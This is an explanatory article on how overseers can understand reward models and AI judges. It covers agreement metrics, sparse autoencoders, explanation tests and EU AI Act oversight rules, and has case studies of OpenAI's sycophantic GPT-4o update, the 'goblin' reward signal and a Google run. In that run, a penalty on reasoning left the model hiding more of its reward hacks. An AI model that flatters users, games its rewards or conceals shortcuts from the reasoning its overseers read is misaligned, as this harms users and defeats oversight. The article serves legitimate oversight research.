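# Making Reward Models and AI Judges Understandable to Human Overseers

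## Automated evaluators and the people who oversee them

An automated evaluator scores or approves an AI system's outputs in place of a person. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use automated evaluators to train new models, compare versions, and decide whether a version is ready for release. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The evaluator scores the policy's answers, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. If high scores don't go to the answers people want, the policy can learn to score highly without doing what the evaluator was meant to reward, a failure known as reward hacking.

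An overseer is a person who is responsible for an evaluator and can change it, overrule it or stop its use. The overseer first has to find out what the evaluator rewards in practice, but its ordinary output often reveals little about this.

Automated evaluators do the grading mainly because there are too many answers for people to grade. Suppose a training run draws 16 answers to each of 100,000 questions. A reader who spent two minutes on each of the 1.6 million answers would need about 53,000 hours, or some 27 years of full-time work, and the policy would have changed long before then. Naru News' *What is a reward model in AI?* describes the usual solution, in which people compare a limited number of answers and a second model learns from their choices to score the rest.

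### Reward models, AI judges and verifiers

That second model is a reward model: a model trained on human comparisons that gives an answer a single score. It learns from preference pairs, each of which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. Most reward models follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, treat as the standard formulation. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

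$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the probability that the person chooses A is $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1)$, which is about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, because only the gap between the scores matters. In training, each pair adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

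By default, an overseer of a reward model sees only a number. A score of 2 means nothing until the overseer can compare it with the score of another answer to the same prompt, and even then they don't see why one answer scored higher.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers, usually with written reasons. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, classes such judges as "generative" reward models and separates pointwise evaluation, which scores one answer at a time, from pairwise evaluation, which picks the better of two. Developers often give the judge a rubric, a set of written grading criteria that sometimes have weights. An overseer can read the rubric, the verdict and the reasons, which can be much more informative than a number alone. But the judge generates its reasons the same way it generates any other text, so they may read well and still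 have little to do with what led to the verdict.

A verifier checks an answer against a fixed standard, such as a test suite, an answer key or a proof checker. Malik and colleagues built one part of their benchmark using small programs that check whether an answer obeys an instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u". An overseer normally sees a pass or a fail and can read the standard to see what the verifier checked, but still has to judge whether the standard covers the task. An answer can avoid the letter "u" and be useless, so Malik and colleagues also checked by hand that obeying the instruction had not spoiled the answers.

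Developers usually combine several scores, called reward signals, into a weighted total. An overseer who understands every signal separately can still miss a problem that comes from the weights.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

Developers most often check a reward model or an AI judge by measuring how often its choices match people's. Even people do not always agree with each other. Naru News reports that in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, two hired raters who compared the same answers made the same choice about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted people's choices about 70% of the time. The worked example also uses the figure 73%, but this is a coincidence.

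People do not always agree with their own earlier judgments either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement between annotators. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) traces part of it to people weighing values such as safety differently, and points out that ordinary reward-model training treats these differences as noise around one true preference. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports repeatedly finding pairs of answers so ambiguous or subjective that even trained annotators struggled to choose. It also reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite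 preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as formatting. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the scores of reward models and AI judges track human ratings much less closely where annotators disagree, or where they rate two answers about equally.

An evaluator that agrees with people 75% of the time may be about as good as another person. Whether one that agrees 90% of the time is excellent depends on the 10% of cases where it disagrees. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers, each with a long one and a short one. People prefer the longer answer in 500 pairs, and the judge agrees with people on 900 of the 1,000.

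| | Judge picks the longer answer | Judge picks the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the longer answer | 480 | 20 |
| People prefer the shorter answer | 80 | 420 |

Of the judge's 100 misses, 80 favour the longer answer. If length had nothing to do with the misses, about 50 would, and 80 or more would come up by chance less than once in a billion tries. A judge with 100 evenly split misses would have the same 90% agreement rate but a very different effect in training. Its errors would partly cancel out over many answers, whereas errors that mostly favour length push the policy towards padding.

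Such a systematic difference between an evaluator's judgments and people's is a discrepancy. If it amounts to a consistent preference for something people do not want, it is a bias. In one example, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave 87 people pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. The same language model wrote both answers, but it could use stored information about the person for only one of them. In the 291 pairs with a clear preference, people chose the personalised answer 45% of the time. An AI judge chose it in 67% of pairs, and a reward model that could read the stored information chose it in 81%. From their rates of agreement with people, 58% and 53%, an overseer could have seen that something was wrong, but not that both evaluators leaned towards personalisation.

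The reward model in that comparison, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, had ranked first on *RewardBench 2*, with 84.1 points out of 100. The two results are compatible because the benchmark measures correctness and was deliberately designed not to test which of two acceptable answers people prefer. Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, keeping to the topic, and ties. Most prompts have four answers, exactly one of them right, and the reward model has to give that one the highest score; guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether every right answer outscores every wrong one without large gaps among the right ones. Reward models also differ from each other a good deal on matters of taste. *Reward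 Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how several of them ranked candidates for the greatest thing, person or concept ever. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, pairs of models averaged 0.55, and models compared with people averaged 0.29.

High agreement can also come about because nearly every case has the same answer. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

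$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect from two raters who use each label as often as these two do, but at random. On one question in the human checks for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on the use of remembered preferences, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time. Chance alone predicted 97.77%, so kappa came out at about zero. The annotators agreed on the common label, and the figure gives no evidence that they could agree on the exceptions. AI judges run into the same problem. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four of them agreed 84.3% of the time on whether the source documents supported an answer, which is less impressive given that 86% of the answers carried the label "fully supported". For an overseer the exceptions are usually the whole point, since an unsupported legal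 claim is the thing the judge is there to catch.

### Looking inside with a sparse autoencoder

Sorting the misses by length works only if someone has thought of length. One way to look for preferences that nobody has thought of is to open up the evaluator. As a language model processes a text, it represents it internally as long lists of numbers, which are hard to read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses such a list as a few active features out of many. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a common version with two steps, encoding and decoding:

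$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's internal list of numbers. The encoder subtracts a fixed baseline $b_{\text{pre}}$, uses the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ to measure how strongly each of many patterns, called features, is present, and sets all but the K strongest to zero. The resulting strengths are $z$. The decoder adds the active features together in those strengths to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. Training minimises the squared difference between the two, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, so the network learns to represent $x$ with a small set of features that preserves most of its information. In the settings used by Zhang and colleagues, $x$ has 4,096 numbers and there are 65,536 possible features, of which at most 192 are active at a time.

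The features come without names. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it and look for what they have in common. Because there are tens of thousands of features, they generally have a language model write the descriptions. A name such as "ethical considerations" is therefore a guess from examples. It can be wrong or too broad, so an overseer should want some evidence for it before acting on it.

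### Explanations, faithful and merely plausible

An explanation in ordinary words can cover a single score, such as "This answer beat the other one because it opened with a summary," or how the evaluator scores in general, such as "Opening with a summary raises the score on most factual questions and lowers it on requests for fiction." An overseer who wants to contest a verdict needs an explanation of that verdict. To decide whether to retrain the evaluator, the overseer needs the general description, because a handful of single explanations may all come from unusual cases.

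Either kind of explanation can be faithful or just plausible. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the judgment, while one that is just plausible sounds right, perhaps because it names something a sensible person would have cared about. Close reading cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers run tests.

One way to test an explanation of a reward model's scores is to edit the answers and check whether the scores change as the explanation predicts. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing or weakening it in the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. They kept everything else as similar as they could. Across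 three reward models, explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4o passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time. A smaller model that they trained on the results of such edits passed 38% to 48% of the time, so more than half of its explanations still failed. Some failures may be due to the edits, since it is difficult to add a summary to an answer without also making it longer.

The other test is whether someone who has read an explanation can predict verdicts they have not seen. GPT-4o's explanations did much better on this test, predicting the reward models' preferences 75% to 79% of the time. But an explanation can predict verdicts without identifying their cause. Long answers tend to have more headings, so "it rewards headings" can predict many verdicts of an evaluator that responds only to length. An overseer who believed that explanation and trained the evaluator to ignore headings would not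 change its response to length. Successful prediction is enough for knowing what to expect from an evaluator, but fixing one requires evidence from interventions.

### What an overseer can do

Once a discrepancy has come to light, an overseer has several possible responses:

- Relabel the data and retrain the evaluator. He and colleagues used a variant: they wrote a suspect habit into the answers people had rejected, left the preferred answers alone, and trained the reward model on the new pairs.
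- Reweight a reward signal, or remove it.
- Edit the evaluator directly, by rewriting a judge's rubric, adding a missing test to a verifier, or changing how much a feature counts towards a reward model's score.
- Overrule a single verdict.
- Send a case to a person. The evaluator's own confidence can help to choose which. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* introduced a new reward model that matched people on 73% of pairs overall and on 89% of the quarter where it was most confident, so human attention would be better spent on the remainder.
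- Block the release of a model trained with the evaluator.
- Roll back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users.

Overruling a verdict does not change the evaluator, which can make the same mistake on the next answer. A rollback protects users quickly but does not repair the training process. Relabelling, reweighting and editing address the cause, but each can introduce a new fault.

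The European Union's AI Act offers a legal list to set beside this one. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which are mainly systems for sensitive uses such as education, employment and law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products. Paragraph 4, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, names five things that the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

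- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- (b) stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, known as automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

Overruling a verdict corresponds to point (d), and blocking a release is roughly a developer's equivalent of point (e). Agreement checks and explanations serve purposes close to points (a) and (c). Nothing in the paragraph corresponds to relabelling, reweighting or editing, because it is about people at the organisation that uses a system, who can refuse its output but generally cannot rebuild it. Point (b) has no counterpart among the interventions because it concerns the overseer's state of mind. Experiments can measure over-reliance,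 but the legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a legal duty to keep people aware of it is awkward to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply the systems, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, it was due to take effect in August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and in August 2027 for the regulated products in Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before the applicable date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly.

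Even after those dates, it will probably not apply to an evaluator used only in training, for two reasons. First, the Act classifies systems by their use. Annex III, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, lists systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", and the European Commission's examples include AI that grades exams counting towards a student's final evaluation. A judge that grades a chatbot's exam answers during training may run on the same software, but its grades don't affect any student. Second, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) reads this as covering post-training, the stage at which developers use reward models.

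Recital 25, also in the AI Act Explorer, limits this exclusion. Any covered system that results from such development must still meet the Act's obligations, and other AI systems used to conduct research and development should remain subject to the Act. How far the Act covers systems a company uses only internally is still an open question, as Apollo Research acknowledges. Either way, Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and scoring a model's training answers is not on the list of high-risk uses. For evaluators that do this, the five abilities are a useful standard of comparison rather than a legal duty.

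### Four questions for each case

Four questions apply to every case below, whichever kind of evaluator it involves:

1. What does the overseer get to see?
2. How does a disagreement with human judgment come to light?
3. What can the overseer then change?
4. Did anyone test the change on a model trained with the evaluator, or only on the evaluator itself?

The fourth is easy to skip, because training a policy takes far more compute than rescoring a benchmark. Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark predict a reward model's usefulness in practice. They first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 ready-made answers, a method called best-of-N sampling, and the benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. Then they used 17 reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. Reward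 models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy when they were built from a different starting model than the policy was. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such a benchmark is necessary for good training but does not guarantee it. An overseer whose correction raises a reward model's benchmark score therefore still does not know how the correction will affect a policy.

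## Two faulty reward signals at OpenAI

Developers often discover that a reward signal is faulty only from the behaviour of a policy trained on it, and sometimes only after release. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases. In April 2025 an update caused ChatGPT to flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In late 2025 OpenAI's models began to mention goblins for no good reason, and the company took several months to find out why.

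### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff make such an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately, combining them into one updated model, and evaluating that model for launch.

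OpenAI first trains a base model to imitate ideal answers from people or existing models, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. It then trains the model with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate its answers. The signals cover questions such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

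The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Adding it was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

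Sycophancy here means pleasing users at the expense of their interests. Besides paying compliments, the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for users' mental health.

### How a change of weights can reverse a ranking

OpenAI's account gives no weights, but an invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the policy writes one candid answer and one flattering answer. The main signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A second signal, which estimates user approval, gives the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the total reward is

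$$R = (1-w)\,r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{approval}}$$

The candid answer therefore gets $0.8 - 0.4w$ and the flattering answer gets $0.5 + 0.4w$. The two are equal when $0.3 = 0.8w$, which gives $w = 0.375$.

| Weight of approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

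Above 0.375, training pushes the policy towards flattery. Each signal's scores are the same in every row, so an overseer who inspected the signals one at a time would find no difference between rows. The main signal scores the candid answer higher, as it should, and the approval signal correctly estimates that users like the flattering one.

Testing each change separately can also miss the problem. Suppose a team wants to add three new signals, each of which scores the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering answer 0.9. With any one of them at a weight of 0.15, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.56, so each signal passes its own test. With all three, the weight of the main signal drops to 0.55 and the flattering answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. OpenAI's changes were not all reward signals, so the real interaction was more complicated. But its early assessment was similar. Each change had looked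 beneficial individually, and together they may have made the model sycophantic.

An overseer also can't tell from the weights alone how much influence each signal has. A signal's effect on the ranking of two answers is its weight multiplied by the gap between their scores on that signal. In the example, the gap is 0.3 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval. If the approval gap were only 0.1, the flattering answer would need an approval weight above 0.75 to win. To know which signal dominates, the overseer needs to see the spread of each signal's scores on real answers as well as the weights.

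The weight approval needs before it changes the model's answer differs from prompt to prompt. On a maths question, a wrong but agreeable answer may score so badly on the main signal that no plausible weight on approval would make up for it. Correctness is harder to judge on a question about a relationship, so a much smaller weight might be enough. Gradually increasing the weight could therefore change the model's behaviour in personal conversations while its maths and coding results stayed the same. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

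### Good results and uneasy testers

Before launch, OpenAI checks a candidate model in several ways. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts to measure its maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but at the time they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Finally, experienced staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".

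The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that work part of its launch checks. It also had not told the expert testers to look specifically for sycophancy. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

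The A/B test was a weaker check than it may have seemed, because it partly counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also the basis of the new reward signal. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good. The result confirmed that training had worked as designed, but it gave little evidence about whether the design was right.

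OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong. It launched the update, and a week later described this as "the wrong call". The decision is understandable, since the testers had not named a specific fault and a company that delayed every release over a feeling would release very little. But the testers were the only check with much chance of catching a behaviour that nobody had written a test for.

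The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began fully rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised a number of changes to its process:

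- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add evaluations for sycophancy, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let interested users try a model early and give direct feedback.
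- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

These promises mostly give overseers better information and more power to stop a release. None of them deals with how OpenAI sets the weights. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, which would have been the most direct test of whether that signal caused the problem. Its explanation is plausible, and it has the best access to the evidence, but it presents the explanation as an early assessment and could be wrong about how much each change contributed.

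### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that was much less serious and much harder to find. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for particular verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Neither word was common enough to seem alarming, and OpenAI did not pursue the matter for a few months.

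With GPT-5.4, both staff and users noticed a larger increase. OpenAI looked at where the words appeared and found that they were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses accounted for the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was

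$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

A Nerdy response thus contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response.

This did not yet show that a reward signal was at fault. The Nerdy personality used a system prompt that asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world, and such a prompt might lead a model to mention goblins even if training had never rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI suspected training because the mentions seemed to increase from one release to the next.

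To find out, OpenAI used Codex, its AI coding tool, to go through outputs from reinforcement learning. For each reward signal, the audit compared the scores of outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of outputs from the same task that contained neither. In an invented example, if three outputs on a task contain "goblin" and average 0.71 on a signal, while five others don't and average 0.64, the uplift for goblins on that task is 0.07. Comparing within a task matters because some tasks may lead to both goblins and high scores, so a comparison across tasks could find an uplift even if the signal didn't respond to goblins.

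The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It scored outputs with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

A signal unaffected by the words should favour them in about half of the datasets. The account doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% is only possible with at least 21. With exactly 21, 16 would show an uplift, and if the datasets were independent, an unaffected signal would favour the words in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the result would be even less likely to occur by chance. OpenAI also examined other signals, which raises the odds that at least one would show such a result by chance, but this signal was already the obvious one to suspect because of where the goblins appeared.

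It is less clear what the signal was rewarding. The audit compared the model's own outputs, which can differ in many ways besides the goblin. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful overall, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. An editing test like the one He and colleagues used would replace "goblin" with a plainer word and score the answer again. What the signal rewarded makes little difference to the policy, since training reinforces everything that high-scoring outputs have in common, including goblins, but it could matter a lot for the repair. If the signal rewarded whimsy in general, removing two words from the training data would not stop the model from picking up others. OpenAI found that its models also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

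Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has since proposed a more general method for this kind of investigation. The method, called Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. The motive is that a developer who knows which pressure produces a misaligned trait can intervene on the cause.

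### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers without it. To see whether the habit was transferring, OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training. Both rose by nearly the same proportion, though their levels could still have been very different. For example, if mentions with the prompt doubled from 40 to 80 per 10,000 answers, mentions without it might double from 0.5 to 1. The parallel rise suggests that training on Nerdy answers changed the model's habits in general. The same network writes both kinds of answer, and nothing in the training procedure keeps what it learns from one prompt from affecting its answers to others.

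*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found something similar in a research setting. When the researchers trained a policy on a reward model without further safeguards, a rewarded pattern could spread to most responses, even in different contexts. They tried to contain this by looking for such patterns during training and adding penalties for them, but a pattern kept spreading until a penalty explicitly covered it.

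Supervised fine-tuning seems to have added to the spread, because developers reuse some of a model's own outputs as training examples. If reinforcement learning has made mentions of goblins more common, some of those examples will contain them, and a model trained to imitate the examples will produce more. Its outputs can then become examples too. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

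The habit could therefore outlast the signal that started it, so OpenAI had to make several changes. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, because its training had begun before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

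OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction told the model never to mention goblins, various other creatures or animals in general "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction can suppress the words, but the learned habit remains in the model. OpenAI also published a command for Codex users who want the goblins back.

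It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether the deeper repair worked. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but OpenAI attributes this to retiring the Nerdy personality, which changed the prompts the model received rather than the model itself. A proper test would need a model trained from the start on filtered data and without the faulty signal, and the account doesn't include one.

### Who could see what, and when

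Before the launch, some testers at OpenAI noticed that something was off when they talked to GPT-4o, but they had no measure of the problem and could not stop the release themselves. The decision-makers had seen their warning but found the numbers more convincing. Users discovered the fault within days. Better tools for inspecting reward signals might have helped the testers argue their case, but the immediate failure was that the decision-makers misjudged which evidence to trust.

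There was no such warning about the goblins. A single mention of a goblin is harmless and perhaps charming, so a tester reading one conversation at a time would have had little reason to object. The pattern became visible only when someone counted words across a very large number of answers. By contrast, a careful reader could recognise sycophancy in a conversation while the aggregate figures looked fine.

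The audit that found the cause used outputs from training, so in principle OpenAI could have run it before release, but it would have needed to know what to look for. The safety researcher who asked about goblins in November gave OpenAI the words to search for, but OpenAI didn't connect them to a reward signal until after GPT-5.4 had launched, and by then GPT-5.5 was in training. This delay is a good argument for methods that search for an evaluator's biases before training, or that turn its preferences into a written rubric, as a method called ARGO does. Someone reading a list of what the Nerdy signal rewarded might have noticed that it included mentions of small mythical creatures.

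It would have been harder to catch the problem with GPT-4o using the same audit, because no single word marks an answer as sycophantic. OpenAI would have needed people or an AI judge to sort the answers first, and an AI judge may itself favor flattery. The audit would also have had to compare scores on the weighted total. Flattering answers would presumably have scored higher on the approval signal at any weight, so comparing that signal alone would not have shown whether the main signal was still strong enough to compensate. Checking the total would have taken little work, since it only requires scoring existing answers again with the proposed weights, but it could not have shown how strongly the policy would respond to training on those scores.

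### A penalty on the reasoning that overseers read

A reward signal can also go wrong because it scores text it was not meant to score. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read this reasoning because a model that takes a shortcut will often mention it there. A model asked to repair a program might write that it will make the program return the values the tests expect instead of fixing the error. An overseer who sees only the finished program and the passed tests could easily miss that.

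Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. An overseer who relied on those terms would have thought the penalty was working well. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

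We can roughly estimate how the number of silent hacks changed. If there were 100 reward hacks in a given period at the start, and hacks then increased by 26%, as the features associated with them did, silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model still disclosed most of its hacks, but it used far fewer of the words that a simple search would look for.

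Google had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first one. But this comparison only covers what the model wrote, so it doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the 26% rise. Reward hacking can increase during reinforcement learning without any penalty on the reasoning.

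Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A policy penalised for the text that overseers read can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and the text alone won't show which happened. In the GPT-4o and goblin cases, overseers could still see the fault in the outputs, whereas in Google's run the training was gradually removing the evidence.

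Training can change a model's reasoning even when penalties are kept away from it. Most reward models score only the final answer, but the answer depends on the reasoning, so habits that earn a high score can spread to the reasoning. In one experiment in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a policy was trained on creative writing prompts from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and the share of its reasoning texts that named the forum grew from 1% to 59%. This effect is milder than the one Google found, since the reasoning becomes more repetitive rather than less candid, but it may still make the reasoning less useful to an overseer.

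Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents, the most recent of which was a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An overseer could check what every reward signal favors and how much weight it has and still miss an error like this, because it is in the code that selects which text each signal receives.

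## Where a reward model's preferences come from

In the cases so far, people found the faults only after a policy had learned them. An overseer could look for faults earlier, because a reward model's preferences exist before anyone uses it to train a policy. Some of these preferences come from the human comparisons in its training data. Others come from its base model, the general-purpose language model that developers train to output a score.

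### Measurable and expressed preferences

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) present a method for listing the preferences in a set of human comparisons without guessing them in advance. They first released it in October 2025. They describe a dataset of preference pairs as the product of three steps:

$$\Pr(p)\cdot\Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot\Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

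Someone writes a prompt $p$, language models usually write the answers $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a person supplies the label $y$. The measurable preferences are the ways the two answers in a pair consistently differ. The expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer people choose. If both answers to every prompt are equally formal, the raters can't express a preference about formality, and a reward model trained on their choices gets no guidance about it.

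How developers produce the answers makes a large difference here. Raters for two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with "diverse values", and these differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. An overseer can check for such differences before paying anyone to label the pairs.

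### From pairs of answers to a list of preferences

Movva and colleagues use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. They subtract one answer's list from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair, and a feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. It needs far fewer features than the 65,536 in Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder because it only has to represent how pairs in one dataset differ. The choice of 32 is still a judgement call. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 32 features gave 24 distinct ones, while one with 128 gave 72. The larger one didn't predict people's choices any better, and more of its features were redundant, but the smaller one leaves out some differences.

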